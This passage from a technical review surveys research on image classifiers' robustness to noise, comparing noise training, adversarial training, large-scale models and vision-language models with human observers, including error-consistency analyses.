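Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which was trained to make it as harmful as possible. This network could choose how the random values were distributed but had to draw each pixel independently. The two networks trained in alternation, so the noise changed as the classifier adapted to it. For a standard ResNet-50, the median distance that Gaussian noise had to move a test picture to cause a misclassification was 39. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised this median to 75, and training with learned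 noise raised it to 137. On corruptions other than noise, though, training with learned noise was only slightly better than training with well-chosen Gaussian noise, with 47.7% accuracy against 47.1%.

Jang and colleagues also found that training on white Gaussian noise helped a great deal with salt-and-pepper noise. The benefits of training did not carry over between white and correlated noise, so a network had to be trained on both to do well on both. Training on correlated noise alone improved accuracy on pictures that contained only high spatial frequencies but reduced it on blurred ones.

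They then searched the web for real photographs of eight types of vehicle in bad weather, used three people's ratings to choose 102 of them, and added 102 clear ones. The standard and noise-trained versions of VGG-19 did equally well on the clear pictures. The noise-trained version was more accurate on the bad-weather pictures, with a reliable advantage on those the raters judged to have moderate or strong noise. The test was small and covered only vehicles, but it suggests that training with artificial noise can help with some kinds of natural noise.

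### Why did the studies disagree?

The studies differed in many ways at once.

| | Geirhos and colleagues (2018) | Rusak and colleagues | Jang and colleagues, transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| Starting point | Random weights | Already trained on ImageNet | Already trained on ImageNet |
| Training noise | Uniform, eight widths up to 0.9 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, SSNR 0.2 |
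| Noise divided by contrast | 0 to 1.7, average 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary pictures in training | None for the specialised networks | Half | Some |
| Accuracy in salt-and-pepper noise after training | Near chance | 57% | Well above the standard network |

The design of the network can't explain the conflict, because Geirhos and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues both used a ResNet-50.

Rusak and colleagues point to the much stronger noise in the earlier study. Relative to image contrast, its strongest noise was more than three times as strong as theirs. But that study also trained with weak noise, and its average noise strength, ignoring clipping, was about the same as theirs. Jang and colleagues trained with noise somewhat stronger than that average and still found good transfer. The few very strong levels may have done harm, but none of these experiments tested that.

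Low contrast made the earlier test harder. Geirhos and colleagues reduced their pictures to 30% contrast before adding salt-and-pepper noise, so every black or white speck differed greatly from the greys around it. Replacing 20% of the pixels in such a picture adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22, or three quarters of the remaining contrast. For the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, that ratio is only 0.38. Such a hard test might have hidden a small benefit, but its difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason, because Jang and colleagues made their salt-and-pepper pictures the same way.

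Including clean pictures in training didn't close the gap. The specialised noise networks never saw an ordinary colour photograph, but the networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise did, and they still scored only 11 to 14% on that noise. The 2018 study trained and tested on the same object images, but this doesn't explain the low scores, since familiarity should have raised them.

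The network's starting point is a more promising explanation. Both studies that found broad transfer began with networks that already recognised clean photographs well. Rusak and colleagues also tried starting from random weights and got worse results. Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with frozen filters suggests a reason: a standard network already has features that work in noise and mainly needs to give them more weight. A network trained from scratch in one kind of noise might instead build features that fit the exact distribution of that noise. This is a guess, because none of these studies changed only the starting point and measured transfer between kinds of noise.

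A comparison with Ford and colleagues' results gives the guess some support. They trained an Inception v3 from scratch, drawing σ between 0 and 0.4 for each picture, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network at a fixed σ of 0.4 with half of the pictures clean, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5%. The difference was larger on impulse noise, where the first network gained 3 points and the second gained 21. But the two methods also differed in the spread of noise levels and the share of clean pictures, so starting from a trained network may explain only part of the difference.

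Training with weak noise can produce a very narrow benefit. Lopes and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with whole-picture noise of σ at most 0.1. This reduced its corruption error by about 10% on uncompressed pictures but by only 2% on the compressed ImageNet-C files. The two figures cover slightly different sets of corruptions, but they suggest that even light compression can make noise unfamiliar to a network trained only on weak noise. Rusak and colleagues also used the compressed files, and their stronger training noise still brought large gains.

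Batch normalisation may also have contributed. A network trained only on heavy uniform noise stores feature statistics that fit that noise, and incorrect statistics alone can ruin accuracy. Recalculating the statistics on salt-and-pepper images would have tested this. Even so, it remains unclear why a network trained on eight kinds of image, including one kind of pixel noise, failed almost completely on another kind of pixel noise.

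### Similarity between training and test

Transfer may depend on how closely the training pictures resemble the test pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance with the features of a standard network. For each distortion, they calculated how much it changes the activity in the network's last hidden layer, on average over many pictures. Two distortions are similar if they change these features in similar ways. The distance from a training method to a test corruption is then:

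distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖ over all sampled training distortions a

Here f(a) is the average change caused by a training distortion, and f(c) is the average change caused by the test corruption.

They used the nearest training distortion rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on pictures with impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures had that noise.

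They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple image changes, such as shifts, rotations and colour effects. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training on distortions closer to the corruption usually meant fewer errors. Some resemblances are easy to miss. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, and glass blur resembles noise because it moves pixels around at random. That may be why noise training improved accuracy on glass blur so much in Rusak and colleagues' experiment.

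If benchmark scores depend on how closely the training images resemble the test corruptions, they may overstate how robust a network is in general. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a standard ResNet-50 did about equally well on both sets. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 with different kinds of training, including AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each picture.

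| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C | Gain over standard, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.9% | 42.3% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7% | 43.4% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 51.2% | 46.1% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Repainted photographs | 47.6% | 44.2% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| AugMix | 50.8% | 47.6% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |

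Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage, and learned noise lost more than half. Five other models, whose robustness came mainly from something other than altered training images, showed no consistent drop, so the new set is unlikely to be simply harder.

The benefits of noise training varied widely within the new set. On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian raised accuracy from 57% to 91% on pictures with scattered dark pixels, but lowered it from 73% to 70% on pictures with brown noise, a kind of correlated noise. Jang and colleagues likewise found that training on white noise doesn't protect a network against correlated noise.

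Similarity still leaves the near-chance results from 2018 unexplained, however. By this measure, Patch Gaussian is close to all the kinds of noise in the benchmark, including impulse noise, so training on uniform noise should have helped with salt-and-pepper noise.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls altering the training pictures a dominant direction in research on corruption and notes that it consistently improves robustness. In its experiments, the deeper layers of a network had fewer robust features under both Gaussian noise and fog. This agrees with the earlier finding that noise disturbs a standard VGG-19 increasingly from layer to layer. The paper tries to repair the non-robust parts of a network instead of relying only on more varied training pictures.

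### Training on designed perturbations

Adversarial training uses designed perturbations instead of random noise. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to label the changed image correctly.

Adversarial training should also help a linear classifier with random noise. The worst change of length ε shifts the score by ε‖w‖, so smaller weights protect against both. Ford and colleagues found a similar link on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training and Gaussian noise training both moved the decision boundary farther from the picture and increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate before it misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training moved the boundary farther. They could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet because no suitable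 adversarially trained network was publicly available.

Rusak and colleagues later tested such networks on ImageNet-C. Two had been trained against changes designed separately for each picture, and one of these also had extra layers to remove noise from its features. A third, an AlexNet, had been trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns designed to cause errors on many pictures.

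| Network | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 29.3% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 20.5% | 19.1% | 12.4% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 35.7% | 34.3% | 29.6% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and extra layers | 35.2% | 34.4% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet, standard | 11.4% | 10.6% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
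| AlexNet, trained on universal perturbations | 20.1% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 22.2% |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse in every kind of noise. ResNet-152 stayed about the same in Gaussian and shot noise but got worse in impulse noise. AlexNet's accuracy in noise nearly doubled.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging noise with other corruptions, because adversarial training can help with noise and still worsen the overall score. Lopes and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had 5% more error than a standard network over all corruptions, and 16% more when they left out noise. If each of the 15 corruptions counts equally, its error on noisy images must have been about 40% lower than the standard network's.

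The same problem affects the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which stronger adversarial training made ResNet-50s more vulnerable to random degradations. That result combines many kinds of distortion, including a 90-degree rotation that cut accuracy by 50%, so it doesn't show that uniform noise in particular became more harmful.

The kind of change allowed in training probably also matters. A common rule limits how much any single pixel may change, so no pixel turns from grey to black during training. Salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, makes such changes. On handwritten digits, Rusak and colleagues found that a network trained under this rule still got 98% right in shot noise but only 55% in impulse noise, where a standard network got 96%. A network trained under a limit on the total pixel distance, which permits large changes to a few pixels, got 97% in impulse noise.

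Universal perturbations may have helped AlexNet because, like random noise, they don't depend on the particular picture. A network that trains against changes tailored to each picture may use much of its capacity on rare patterns that random noise almost never produces. It also loses more accuracy on clean pictures. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 got only 60.5% of them right, compared with about 75% for the standard network. Training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 left clean accuracy almost unchanged and also made the network somewhat more resistant to designed perturbations, raising accuracy from 41% to 49% under one limit on their size.

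## Do larger models trained on more data still fail in noise?

Many newer networks were trained on ten to several hundred times as many pictures as ImageNet's training set, usually without deliberately added noise. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether such networks had caught up with people. They gave 17 sets of altered pictures to 52 models and 90 people. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets, including the one with uniform noise.

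### The 2021 comparison

Twelve of the sets each used one kind of change, such as noise, blur, rotation or reduced contrast, usually at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, repainted photographs and cue-conflict images. People made 85,120 judgements under the earlier laboratory procedure, viewing each picture for 200 milliseconds and choosing from 16 categories. People and networks saw the same 224 by 224 pixels, which removed a small advantage people had in 2017.

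The scores exclude undistorted pictures and any distortion level at which people were right less than 20% of the time. For uniform noise, this left five of the eight widths, the largest being 0.35. The 2017 networks had performed at chance at that width.

The table gives average accuracy over all 17 sets for some of the models.

| Model | Training pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
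| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50, large-scale training | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 43.4% |

Noisy Student is a large convolutional network that learned partly from labels produced by an earlier network. The "noise" in its training was altered pictures and randomly switched-off units, not pixel noise. It beat the human average by a wide margin, and the ViT-L trained on 14 million pictures also beat the human average. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures.

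Training set size affected accuracy more than anything else the researchers compared. With its design unchanged, ResNet-50 gained 12 points from training on 940 million pictures, although the labels and training method also differed.

Two features of the test favoured the models. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time, so the test only shows that the models beat people who get a brief look. The noisy pictures came from the researchers' earlier experiments, and networks trained on ImageNet had probably learned from the clean originals. But the older networks had the same advantage, so this can't explain why the newer ones did so much better.

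### Robust to noise without seeing any

A network can also become more robust without extra data. Eight of the 52 models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels. Five averaged between 47% and 57%, much like networks trained with labels. The other three, trained with SimCLR, averaged 60%, 64% and 68%, and the wider networks did better. The SimCLR networks did especially well in uniform noise, at low contrast and on pictures without coarse patterns.

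The robustness came largely from the way SimCLR alters its training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks of two widths that had been trained with labels on pictures altered the same way, and these networks coped with noise just as well.

None of the alterations added noise, so a network can become more robust to noise without training on noisy pictures. Blur, one of the alterations, may have helped by removing fine detail and pushing the network to also use coarser patterns, but the experiment did not test each alteration separately.

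### Beyond ImageNet-C

By 2025, ImageNet-C had become less useful for comparing the best models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) evaluated 58 models in *LAION-C* and found that scores had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 everyday categories. This doesn't mean that models had solved the full benchmark, which is much harder because it has 1,000 categories.

The researchers then designed six distortions that should be out-of-distribution (unlike the training images) even for models trained on billions of web pictures. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, one redraws it in short vertical lines, and a "glitch" shifts strips sideways and misaligns the colours. Another lightens and darkens alternate squares, and the last two cover the photograph with geometric shapes or with small patches of other pictures. Nineteen people took the test and saw each picture for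 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G, a large vision transformer | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Glitch | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
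| Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
| Patches | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

EVA-G beat the best person overall, but the best person did better on the mosaics, lines and glitches. Two of EVA-G's largest leads came from pictures where shapes or patches covered more than 60% of the object, even at the mildest level. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise such pictures partly from the visible background, so these leads don't show that EVA-G recognises the object itself better than a person does.

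ResNet-50 scored less than half as much as the average person, so networks trained only on ImageNet remained far behind people on unfamiliar distortions. But none of the six distortions is additive noise, so the test is only indirect evidence of how networks handle noise.

### Vision-language models in Gaussian noise

Vision-language models use words to answer questions about pictures. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues tested ten of them on noisy pictures in September 2026 (*Geometric Parrots*). A program drew 680 pictures of things like block towers, gear trains and clock faces, with five questions about each. The researchers then added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40 grey levels.

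On the 0–1 scale, 40 grey levels is 0.157, between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. But all three colours of a pixel received the same random value, whereas ImageNet-C draws a separate value for each colour. At the same standard deviation, the shared value changes brightness about one and a half times as much.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at 40 grey levels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
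| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% | −6.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.4% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 47.1% | −2.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.4% | 42.4% | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.1% | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4% | 40.3% | −2.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 41.8% | 39.4% | −2.4 |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 34.4% | −4.3 |

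No model's score collapsed, and the largest drop was 6.1 points. But the point drops understate the effect of noise, because always giving the most common answer would score about 34%. Claude Opus 5 lost over a fifth of its margin above that baseline, and Inkling lost nearly all of its small margin. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost nothing by either measure.

The researchers inspected examples of every type of picture at every noise level and judged them all readable, but they did not measure human accuracy. The pictures were computer drawings, whose clean lines and flat colours may survive noise better than the details of a photograph. The results are good evidence that moderate noise no longer causes wholesale failure in such models, but they don't show whether these models handle noise as well as people do.

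Noise can also change what happens inside a model without affecting its answers much. In *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller open model that cuts each picture into 576 pieces. They ranked the pieces by how much attention the model's image encoder gave them. With the weakest Gaussian noise, only about two of the top 15 pieces stayed in the top 15. The model's scores hardly changed, probably because neighbouring pieces carry much the same information.

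Heavier noise did lower the scores. To save computation, the researchers kept only some of the pieces. With 144 pieces chosen by one common method, LLaVA scored 0.322 out of 1 on open-ended questions about clean pictures. Replacing 10% of the pixels with black or white reduced this to 0.301, and replacing half reduced it to 0.208.

### Where mild noise still causes failure

Small networks trained for one narrow task can still fail badly. In the 2026 driver-monitoring experiment by Florez-Zela, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye as closed in noise of only 10 grey levels. Overall accuracy would have hidden this failure, because a network that always outputs "closed" would be right on the 86% of test pictures that showed closed eyes.

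The experiment instead used macro-F1, which gives both categories equal weight. For each category, F1 combines precision (the share of the network's answers for that category that are right) with recall (the share of the category's pictures that the network finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A network that classifies every image as "closed" has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 1 for closed eyes, which gives an F1 of 0.92. Its F1 for open eyes is 0, so its average F1 is 0.46. Both networks had exactly this score in mild noise. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, scored 0.97 in mild noise and 0.81 at 40 grey levels.

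All six networks in the experiment were trained first on ImageNet, then on about 70,000 infrared pictures of eyes from 26 people. These pictures varied in rotation, brightness and contrast, but had no added noise. Florez-Zela also trained the same designs on ordinary video frames of people blinking. To pass a safety test, a network had to recognise at least half of the open eyes and half of the blinks under every tested level of noise, blur and brightness. All six failed, though DeiT-Tiny came closest, with 31% in its worst case.

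Pre-training on many pictures doesn't always prevent large drops in accuracy either. *HOLE* describes a vision transformer trained on the larger, 14-million-picture version of ImageNet and then on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. It got 96.0% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right and 91.5% with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced 10% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 62.0%. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the model has few pixels over which to average the noise.

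The same study tested a ResNet-50 that scored 89.5% on clean pictures. Noise disrupted its internal representations much more than the transformer's. But the two networks were trained on different numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures, so the comparison can't show that the transformer design caused the difference.

### Better features or familiar noise?

Models trained on web pictures may cope with noise because they have learned better features, or because their training data already contained noisy pictures. Li and colleagues give several reasons to take the second explanation seriously. One is that they searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found pictures with the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, including noise.

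Even a tiny share of noisy pictures could matter. If one in a thousand of the 400 million pictures in LAION-400M were noisy, a model trained on the dataset would get 400,000 noisy pictures, nearly a third the size of ImageNet's training set. Mintun and colleagues found that a network can learn to handle impulse noise unless almost none of its training pictures contain it.

Li and colleagues also measured how closely the test pictures resemble LAION. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network computes for two sets of pictures:

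distance = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two sets, and the matrices C₁ and C₂ describe how the features vary together. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same averages and variation have a distance of 0. ImageNet-C was at a distance of about 40 from LAION, and LAION-C about 70. This shows that ImageNet-C is less foreign than LAION-C to models trained on web pictures. But the distance also depends on what the pictures depict, and it doesn't measure how many noisy pictures LAION contains.

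The researchers also point out that models find LAION-C harder than ImageNet-C, but this is weaker evidence because people find LAION-C hard too. Fine-tuning shows more clearly how much familiarity can help. A large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION pictures averaged 57% accuracy on the six new distortions, and 88% after fine-tuning on about 336,000 pictures with those distortions. If a model has already learned from noisy pictures, its accuracy in noise may therefore overstate how well it would cope with a new kind of distortion.

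Exposure can't be the whole explanation, however. The SimCLR networks became more robust to noise without training on noisy pictures, and the best models matched or beat people on the distortions in LAION-C, which they had very probably never seen. Training on web pictures also isn't enough to make a network robust. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that learned from the same 400 million web pictures but used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer, and it did poorly on nearly all of the altered pictures.

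Better labels are an unlikely explanation too. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but when the researchers used CLIP to relabel the whole dataset and trained a new ResNet-50 on it, the model was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50.

Most plausibly, exposure to noisy pictures in training explains some of the progress on common kinds of noise, and better features explain the rest. Researchers could measure each share by training the same model on web pictures with and without the noisy ones, but none of these studies did so.

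### Does the transformer design help?

The answer seems to depend on how much data a network learns from. Grouping the 52 models from 2021 by design and training data, and averaging their published scores over the 17 sets, gives the following:

| Training data | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 54.0% (37 models) | 64.8% (3 models) |
| More than ImageNet | 69.7% (9 models) | 70.3% (3 models) |

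Transformers led by 11 points when the models were trained on ImageNet alone, but the lead almost disappeared with more data. This fits the statistical analysis by Geirhos and colleagues, who found no general effect of transformers on accuracy but did find that the effect of design depended on the amount of data.

The 11-point lead probably overstates the benefit of the transformer design, because the convolutional group includes old and very small networks, such as AlexNet, and the transformer group has only three models. The smallest of those three, ViT-S, scored 57.9%, just two points more than a standard ResNet-50.

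The results from Li and colleagues also suggest that the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer matters little when both learn from a very large dataset. Two of their largest models had trained on the same two billion LAION pictures. On the new distortions, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-XXL scored 54.8% and the transformer ViT-H scored 57.3%.

Among the driver-monitoring networks, DeiT-Tiny performed best in noise, but EfficientFormer-L1, which also uses attention, classified almost every eye as open in noise of 25 grey levels. Florez-Zela concludes that the results don't support a general advantage for transformers.

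## When accuracy is equal, do networks and people make the same mistakes?

By 2021, the best models were more accurate in uniform noise than people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. But even equal accuracy wouldn't show that a network and a person process pictures the same way. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 noisy pictures right. They might miss the same 20, or the person might miss 20 dark pictures while the network misses 20 with cluttered backgrounds.

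### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It compares two observers picture by picture and counts an agreement whenever both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure allows for chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

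Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's judgements:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 68% of pictures (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

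*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their observed agreement. In the example, copying on 25% of pictures and answering independently on the rest gives an agreement of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76.

κ can't reach 1 when people and a network differ in accuracy. In uniform noise of width 0.1, people were right 75% of the time and VGG-16 was right 44% of the time. Even if VGG-16 had failed on every picture that people failed on, the two would have disagreed on 31% of pictures, and κ would have been at most about 0.4. So a low κ can reflect a difference in accuracy as well as a difference in which pictures each finds hard.

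In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to earlier answers from people and networks trained on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images, the average κ between people was 0.331. Between ResNet-50 and people it was 0.068, slightly lower than AlexNet's 0.080. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The networks made very similar mistakes to each other despite their different designs. However, none of these images had added noise.

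### Shared errors in noise

The noise experiments published in 2018 couldn't show whether networks and people make the same mistakes, because different people had seen different pictures. For their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues collected new answers by showing each set of pictures to between four and ten people.

On twelve of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, the best models had overtaken people, and more robust models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches, people were still ahead, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people.

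Differences in accuracy may explain part of this contrast. On the five sets, models came closer to human accuracy as they improved, which raised the highest κ they could reach. On the twelve sets, further improvement moved the best models away from human accuracy, which lowered that limit. But equal accuracy doesn't by itself produce a high κ, so the better models did share more errors with people on sketches and the other four sets.

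The table gives averages over all 17 sets.

| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, 14 million pictures | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50, 940 million pictures | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Widest ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR | 67.7% | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 0.240 |
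| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more like people's. SimCLR, one of the networks that did unusually well in uniform noise, made errors that were less like people's than those of a standard ResNet-50. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 less accurate but made its errors somewhat more like people's.

Many of the differences between models are too small to interpret. Two ResNet-50s with ordinary training scored 0.208 and 0.178, a larger gap than the one between ViT-L and the standard ResNet-50. When Klein and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the answers and recalculated every score, each model's 95% confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The main result still held, with people agreeing with each other more than with any model.

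Networks may share errors because they learn from the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that sufficiently flexible networks pick up the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to predict the category in the training set. On edge drawings, κ was 0.68 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ImageNet, but only 0.10 between that ResNet-50 and another trained on repainted photographs. Changing the training pictures mattered more than changing the network design on these drawings, but on silhouettes the two κ values were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

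### Which noisy pictures are hard?

If networks make the same errors as each other because of their training pictures, training them on noisy pictures might make their errors more like people's. Jang and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on noisy pictures, and it could recognise objects through more noise than any of the 20 people in their first experiment. In a second experiment, they tested whether the same pictures were hard for both the network and people.

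Twenty people watched each of 800 pictures emerge from white noise. The SSNR, the picture's share of the mix, started at 0 and rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. Participants pressed a key when they thought they could name the object, and earned more for correct answers at a lower SSNR. They then used the mouse to mark the parts of the picture they had relied on.

People were right 90.3% of the time, so the researchers defined each network's threshold for a picture as the SSNR at which it reached 90% accuracy. The correlation between these thresholds and people's was 0.24 for a standard VGG-19 and 0.53 for the noise-trained one. Both had received the same amount of extra training on the 16 categories, so the difference came from the noise. Squaring the correlations shows that the two networks account for about 6% and 28% of the variation in human thresholds.

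When the researchers split the people randomly into two groups of ten, the groups' average thresholds correlated at 0.94. That is a demanding standard for a single network, because averaging over ten people removes much of their individual variation. If that variation is independent from person to person, a correlation of 0.94 between groups implies one of about 0.6 between two individuals, and just under 0.8 between one person and the average of 20. The noise-trained network's correlation of 0.53 is still below that last figure, but the gap is much smaller than the gap to 0.94.

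The correlations also leave out about a tenth of the pictures because the researchers could not measure a reliable threshold for them. These include pictures that a network got wrong even without noise, so excluding them may make networks seem more humanlike than they are.

Jang and colleagues traced each network's decision back to the pixels that contributed to it, then compared those regions with the ones people had marked. Both networks relied on regions similar to people's when the SSNR was at least 0.8, but only the noise-trained network did so in stronger noise. Thompson cautions that several researchers have questioned whether such tracing methods are valid, though she suggests that the match with the human regions may be indirect evidence that this one is valid.

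### A closer match to brain activity

The researchers also compared both networks with their brain scans of eight people viewing 48 clean and noisy images. For every pair of images, they calculated how similar the responses were in each brain area and in each layer of VGG-19. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. This method only compares which images produce similar responses in a brain area and in a layer, so it doesn't require matching individual neurons to individual units.

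The two networks matched the brain equally well in their first three layers. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network matched it better. In early visual areas, the match stayed high until layer 16 and then dropped sharply. In the higher areas that respond to objects, it stayed high or rose in the last three layers, which represent categories more than visual detail.

Noise training therefore made the network's internal activity more like the brain's and its answers more like people's. But 32 of the 48 images were noisy, and a standard network tends to respond to very different noisy pictures in much the same way. Any change that made the network tolerate noise might have improved the match, even if it used different features from the brain. Thompson adds that an experiment with only two kinds of noise can't show whether a network generalises to new distortions as people do.

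### Does the answer depend on difficulty?

Averaging over weak and strong distortion can hide changes in agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the conditions of the 2021 experiments by how hard people found them, using their scale of lost human accuracy. They fitted a mixture of four bell curves to the scores to get four groups, called reference, near, far and extreme. They left out the extreme conditions when comparing models because people did no better than chance on them.

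They tested 31 models using the average of two measures. One was error consistency. The other, misclassification agreement, considers only pictures that both observers get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong category, beyond chance. The researchers then divided by the agreement between people in the same condition:

alignment ratio = agreement between model and people / agreement between people

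In near conditions, convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP had higher ratios than vision transformers. In far conditions, vision-language models and transformers had similar ratios, both higher than those of convolutional networks. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and detailed results support the order given here. No model came close to the agreement between people.

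Uniform noise followed the same pattern. In near conditions, convolutional networks agreed well with people on both measures, while transformers did not. In far conditions, the error consistency of convolutional networks fell almost to zero.

That fall in κ may mostly reflect lost accuracy. At a noise width of 0.35 in the 2017 experiment, people scored about 46% and the networks about 6%. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.15, whatever features the networks use.

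The families also differ in their training. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models learned from far larger collections of captioned pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effects of design, data and language.

Xu and colleagues also found that people's errors were more alike under mild distortion than under severe. They suggest that mild distortion mainly affects pictures that were already somewhat ambiguous, so most people get the same ones wrong. Under severe distortion, the errors depend more on the individual.

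### Which categories get confused?

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike, but knowing whether a network mistakes a cat for a dog or for a bottle helps us understand it. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied whether such confusions are equally common in both directions. If an observer calls 10% of cats "dog" and 2% of dogs "cat", the difference is 0.08.

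The analysis used the 2018 answers that people and networks gave for images with twelve kinds of distortion. The 16 image categories form 120 pairs, and each pair can be confused in two directions, by mistaking A for B or B for A. Breadth is the share of pairs with any difference between the two directions, and strength is the average difference in those pairs.

| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
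| People | 71% | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 54% | 0.141 |
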